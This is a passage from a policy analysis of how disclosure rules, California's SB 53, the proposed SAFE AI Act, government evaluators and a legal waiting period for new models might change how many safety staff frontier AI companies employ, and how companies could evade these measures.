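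Disclosing moderator numbers gave officials a specific question to ask X, though it didn't oblige the company to rehire anyone. A similar rule for AI would make managers more hesitant to cut a safety team. But the moderator figures can overstate staffing, because a person who reads three languages may appear in three rows, and a platform can count outside contractors who work for it only part of the time. To avoid this, an AI disclosure rule would need to require full-time equivalents and fixed definitions.

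California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also protects employees who assess those risks if they report a serious danger, which makes it safer for a tester to object. The law doesn't require companies to employ any particular number of safety staff or disclose how many they have, so it affects hiring only if a company's framework includes commitments that require staff to carry out, such as an independent review before every release.

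The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes. That is far below the $120 million that would make hiring worthwhile in the release-gate example, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent. A company can also avoid violations by writing a vaguer framework.

The law's effect depends heavily on how California applies it. Marta Ziosi and twelve colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the state's choices will matter for AI governance worldwide. The most useful choice for staffing would be to ask companies who carries out each promised test and how long it takes them.

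SB 53 has also avoided being overridden by federal law so far. In June 2026, a draft House bill proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three main bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

### Liability and evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of those three bills. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, or around the beginning of 2029 if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027.

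The draft would address the externality directly by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In the example of the ten testers, the company bore $1 billion of a $5 billion accident. If it also had to pay the other $4 billion, it would want fifty testers. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the company would expect to pay $3 billion and would want thirty.

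Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed for its share sale, which then raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if it spent none of this, the money would cover only about a fifth of a $1 trillion disaster, and its shares would be worth little afterwards. A company could also limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

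Amodei wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI laws. This standard could help safety teams if courts treated understaffing them as carelessness. But it could also encourage companies to hire people who document precautions instead of people who find problems. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not enough alone.

The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Evaluators who spend months at a company can see whether people with "safety" in their job title do safety work, which would make relabelling much harder. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model, so companies would have the same reason to hire reviewers as under a release gate, but they could not waive the requirement. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For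 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also lists civil penalties for companies that commit violations.

One provision comes close to a staffing rule by letting CAISI, the government's centre for evaluating AI, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development. A company that wanted to use more AI agents might then have to employ more people to check their work. It could evade the requirement by giving each person more to approve than they can read, so CAISI would have to consider the time spent on each decision as well as the number of approvals.

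CAISI may be too small for this role. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it is tiny, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. If a few officials had to test every frontier model, they would either hold up releases for months or approve models after a brief look.

The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that companies either run their own safety tests or choose who runs them. A company choosing its own tester can look for a lenient one, so a regulator should assign the tester.

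Outside testing could temporarily worsen safety staffing inside companies. A White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If five companies each needed 20 auditors with the skills of a safety researcher, those 100 people would be about a sixth of the technical safety field in the 2025 count. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that licensing private testers would bring investment and talent into the work. That may well happen, but training the newcomers would take time.

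### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's essay of November 2026 also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from building better successors faster than people can check them. No law requires it yet, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

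Making capability researchers wait to use a new model, while safety teams use it at once, would make researchers slightly more useful in safety work relative to capability work. Suppose a company trains a new model every 180 days, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. With a 60-day wait, capability researchers would have the new model for two thirds of that time, so their average gain would be 13 percent. A safety researcher's output would rise by about 6 percent relative to theirs. With a 14-day wait, the difference would be about 1 percent, too small for a manager to notice when filling a post.

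The delay itself would probably matter more to safety teams. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the 373 safety staff in Olson's count worked through the extra 126 days, they would add about 129 person-years of work, as much as 43 more people would add in three years.

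Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reaches similar figures, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Both estimates use a model by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not fully independent. Lifland also estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

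Companies could evade a waiting period by relabelling research, just as they could evade a floor. Häggström, who considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, quotes Anthropic's promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The promise covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". A team that trains models to follow instructions could say its aim was alignment and start on the first day. A company could also release many small improvements, none of which counted as a much more capable model. Lifland's estimate rests on the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every one of them.

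A simpler rule would bar all research use of the new model, but it would also stop safety researchers from using it. A better compromise might be to let them use it in a separate computing environment, where outside evaluators check which projects were run.

Amodei also wants governments to block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland supports giving governments this power but expects constant disputes over what is safe enough, and would rather limit the compute that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap is easier to check. If it exempted safety work, it would make safety a better use of a researcher's time, but companies would again have a strong reason to label their research as safety work.

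### Matching measures to causes

| Why safety gets too few people | Measures that address the cause | What they need in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Legal waiting periods and release gates; liability | They must apply to all the leading companies |
| Poor measurement inside the company | Planted flaws, pay and promotion based on them, rotation | Someone outside the team must judge the results |
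| Lack of authority | Gates that leaders can't waive, embedded evaluators, the EU's rule on resources | The people who can say no must not depend on the launch team |

The table omits minimum shares for safety because they address none of these causes. A company subject to a minimum would still have the same reasons to keep its safety staff small, so it would be tempted to relabel other work as safety. Staffing disclosure doesn't remove a cause either, but it lets outsiders see whether the other measures are working.

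Voluntary measures can help with measurement and authority, since a company can change its own promotion rules and reporting lines without losing customers, but they do little about competition. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's share filing indicates that the company will let in evaluators unilaterally but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. Race models suggest that this is the rational position for a company whose rivals won't follow.

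A waiting period and a release gate both slow every company down, but only the gate gives companies a reason to hire more safety researchers. A 60-day wait gives safety researchers more time, but it lasts 60 days however many of them a company employs. A gate that opens when the review is complete rewards the company that can finish first, so some of the competition between companies becomes competition for good reviewers.

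The same reward also tempts companies to review carelessly. A legal gate therefore needs evaluators who can reject a poor review and make the company redo it. Once a rushed review takes longer than a thorough one, a manager who wants to launch early has a reason to fill the empty post with a good tester.
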